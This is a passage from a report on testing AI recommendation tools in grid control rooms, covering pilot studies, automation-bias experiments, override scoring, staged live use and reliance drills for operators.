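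The participant was slower with the tool in four scenarios and faster in three. If the tool made no difference, a result at least this unfavourable to it would occur by chance half the time. Memory also affected the times, because the participant had already seen one scenario twice and solved it immediately. The study can't show whether the tool saves time, and the paper presents it mainly as a demonstration of the method.

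A test with one participant can still show that a tool has faults. The tool identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation before using it. It also recommended cutting off customers too often, and the participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. Developers have enough evidence to fix both problems, but they would need a larger sample to estimate how many operators would follow a needless recommendation to cut off customers.

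The pilot also shows why a trial should score operators' final actions. In one scenario, the participant found a plan on the study screen that solved every problem, then left out one of its steps when acting on the simulated grid. The participant was confident the shorter version would work, but it left some limits broken. If the researchers had scored only the plan on the study screen, they would have recorded a complete success.

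Monash University's study examined where operators look while they work. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5*, fitted two staff members at Australia's AEMO with eye-tracking glasses for three one-hour training scenarios. Each desk had seven screens, and staff made heavy use of 10 to 12 of the 28 applications involved in the scenarios.

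In the first scenario, both participants looked most at the same screen, which received 31% of one person's fixations and 37% of the other's. Their habits otherwise differed, partly because staff arrange the windows as they like. Two people are too few to show what is typical, and the researchers didn't test a recommendation tool, but the result is a good reason to run trials on each operator's own screen layout. An operator may miss a warning on a rarely used screen, and a trial with a single window open wouldn't reveal this. GridOptions could have this problem too, since it was still a standalone tool in 2025, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

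### How readily people follow a wrong recommendation

Most experiments that did plant faults come from aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test in which 80 students carried out simple flight tasks. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

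Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

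Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The published averages imply that students with the aid did about 13 percentage points better when it was right and about 52 points worse when it failed. If every event matters equally, such an aid is worth having as long as it fails on less than about a fifth of events. This threshold is rough because the researchers scored some of the failures more leniently than the other events. Events in a control room also don't matter equally, since one missed overload can outweigh hundreds of routine instructions.

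A second experiment tested possible remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither kind of error became less common when students worked in pairs, were told that they must verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is a reason for control rooms to be cautious about relying on a second operator to catch errors, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic to do and may have been distracted.

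Some pilots made the same mistake, so it isn't limited to students working for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available. Afterwards the pilots said that such a message wasn't enough by itself to diagnose a fire. Asking operators whether they would check a recommendation is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do.

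Ziadeh and Knoche offer a more hopeful view of experts. In their survey of AI tools for data analysis, nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Many of the studies that found strong bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Three studies of experts doing familiar work did find bias, but it was much weaker.

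People may check more carefully when they understand the work and are accountable for the result. However, the survey compares different studies of different tools, so expertise may not explain the difference. Many of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the count is uncertain. The pilots are an exception to the pattern, since they were experts responding to a familiar kind of alarm. A control room could reasonably expect its operators to do better than students, but it should still test them.

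*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined data from 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which is roughly the step from a forecast to a recommended dispatch.

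Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If they are right, the average from 18 experiments is a reason to look for a problem in a new dispatch tool, but it can't predict the size of the problem. A control room has to measure that by testing its own operators on its own tool.

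### Scoring overrides

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Operators override 80, including 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound recommendations | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The operators caught 30 of the 50 errors (60%) and rejected 50 of the 950 sound recommendations (about 5%). Only 30 of their 80 overrides were right, but overriding still reduced the share of accepted recommendations that were wrong from 5% to 2.2%.

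Whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

net benefit = 30 × harm avoided per error caught − 50 × cost per sound recommendation rejected

In the earlier dispatch example, doing without battery B for an hour cost £1,080. If rejecting each sound recommendation costs that much, the 50 mistaken overrides cost £54,000. The 30 correct overrides must then save more than £1,800 each on average for the control room to come out ahead. If they prevent an average loss of £1,000 each, letting operators intervene costs the control room £24,000 overall, but if the average is £5,000, it saves £96,000.

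This assumes that operators always replace a wrong recommendation with a good one. If only 20 of the 30 replacements work, each of those 20 has to save more than £2,700. Replacing a sound recommendation can also be dangerous, for example if the new action overloads another line, so reviewers should score the replacement as well as the decision to override.

The raw override rate doesn't show any of this. The three crews in the next table all override 8% of recommendations, and each uncaught error does £5,000 of damage.

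| Crew | Errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew above | 30 of 50 | 50 | £96,000 |
| A crew that overrides at random | 4 of 50 | 76 | −£62,080 |
| A crew that catches every error | 50 of 50 | 30 | £217,600 |

Skip rates and the use rates that suppliers report for water plants have the same weakness, because neither records which recommendations were wrong.

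Overrides can also become harmful when the tool improves. Suppose a new version makes only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the original crew still catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of sound recommendations. The crew now catches six errors and rejects about 52 sound recommendations. At the same costs, the overrides lose about £26,000, because there are fewer errors to catch, not because the operators have become worse. They would need to override more selectively, unless the remaining errors cost more than about £9,400 each, which would make the current overrides worthwhile.

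If every decision counts equally, the tool alone is right 95% of the time in the original example. Adding the operators lowers this to 93%, because they correct 30 errors but reject 50 sound recommendations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.

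Those experiments mostly measured accuracy and didn't involve grids, so they don't show that control rooms should remove the operator. An operator who lowers accuracy from 95% to 93% can still be worth having if the 30 errors they catch include one that would have cut off a city. But the meta-analysis is a good reason for a trial to measure the tool alone, the operators alone, and the two together, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the combination is better than either alone.

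In live use, the 20 wrong recommendations that operators accepted are the hardest to count, because nobody flagged them. If a careful review takes ten minutes, checking all 920 accepted recommendations takes about 153 hours. Reviewers could instead check a random tenth in about 15 hours and multiply the errors they find by ten. On average they would find two, which gives the correct total of 20. But they could easily find only one and estimate that operators catch 75% of errors, or find four and estimate 43%. Reviewers should also judge each recommendation before they learn whether the operator accepted it, so that the operator's decision doesn't influence theirs.

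### Limited live use

Live use can start on one desk, in daytime, when the grid has capacity to spare. The tool should begin in advisory mode, and if it later moves to approval mode, there should be a cap on the size of each instruction. Staff should stop live use if operators can't take over within the time allowed, or if the log doesn't save what the operators saw.

A tool can complete a trial without a serious error and still make many in a year of use. Suppose it produces 12 sets of instructions an hour for eight hours a day, and none of the 1,920 sets produced over 20 days contains a serious error. If the sets were independent, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 640. At that rate, a tool running every five minutes all year would make about 160 serious errors. The cap on each instruction therefore has to stay in place after the trial, and one month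 without serious errors isn't enough to justify automatic mode.

Operators' behaviour also changes as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of computer-assisted decisions, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 accounted for repeated use. They suggest measuring four effects. The table uses invented scores for the number of good decisions out of 100.

| Situation after three months | Good decisions |
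|---|---|
| Operators have never used the tool | 85 |
| Operators use it for the first time | 91 |
| Operators have used it throughout | 88 |
| Operators have used it throughout, then lose it | 80 |

The immediate gain is six (91 − 85). Getting used to the tool reduces this by three (88 − 91), leaving an overall gain of three. Unaided skill falls by five (80 − 85). A one-week trial would show only the gain of six, and a longer trial that never switched the tool off would not measure the loss of skill.

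To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. This would be difficult in a control room. Operators share decisions, so the trial would have to assign whole crews, and a control room with six crews would have only one or two in each group. Several system operators could combine their results if they used the same tool. The method also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, so the supplier would have to postpone updates.

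### Scoring after the trial

A control room needs to keep testing its operators after the trial ends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions periodic staff tests and "reliance drills" as ways to find out whether people depend too much on AI. The quarterly simulator sessions could serve as these drills if trainers included seeded faults and recorded the results the same way each time.

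If each of 20 operators faces one fault a quarter in drills, the control room collects 80 results a year. That is enough to notice a large drop in the room's overall performance but far too few to rank individuals. An operator who misses two of four faults in a year may be careless, unlucky or using a badly designed screen. Managers should use the results to improve training and the tool, because operators who expect a penalty for missing a fault have a reason to reject anything doubtful during the drill.

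An update can make old test results irrelevant, so staff should repeat shadow running and then a short simulator trial, with faults suited to what has changed. If the supplier has retrained a load forecast, trainers could plant a wrong forecast for weather that the old version handled well. If only the screen has changed, the error rate from shadow running is still valid, but operators may catch a different share of the errors, so staff can skip shadow running and repeat only the simulator trial.
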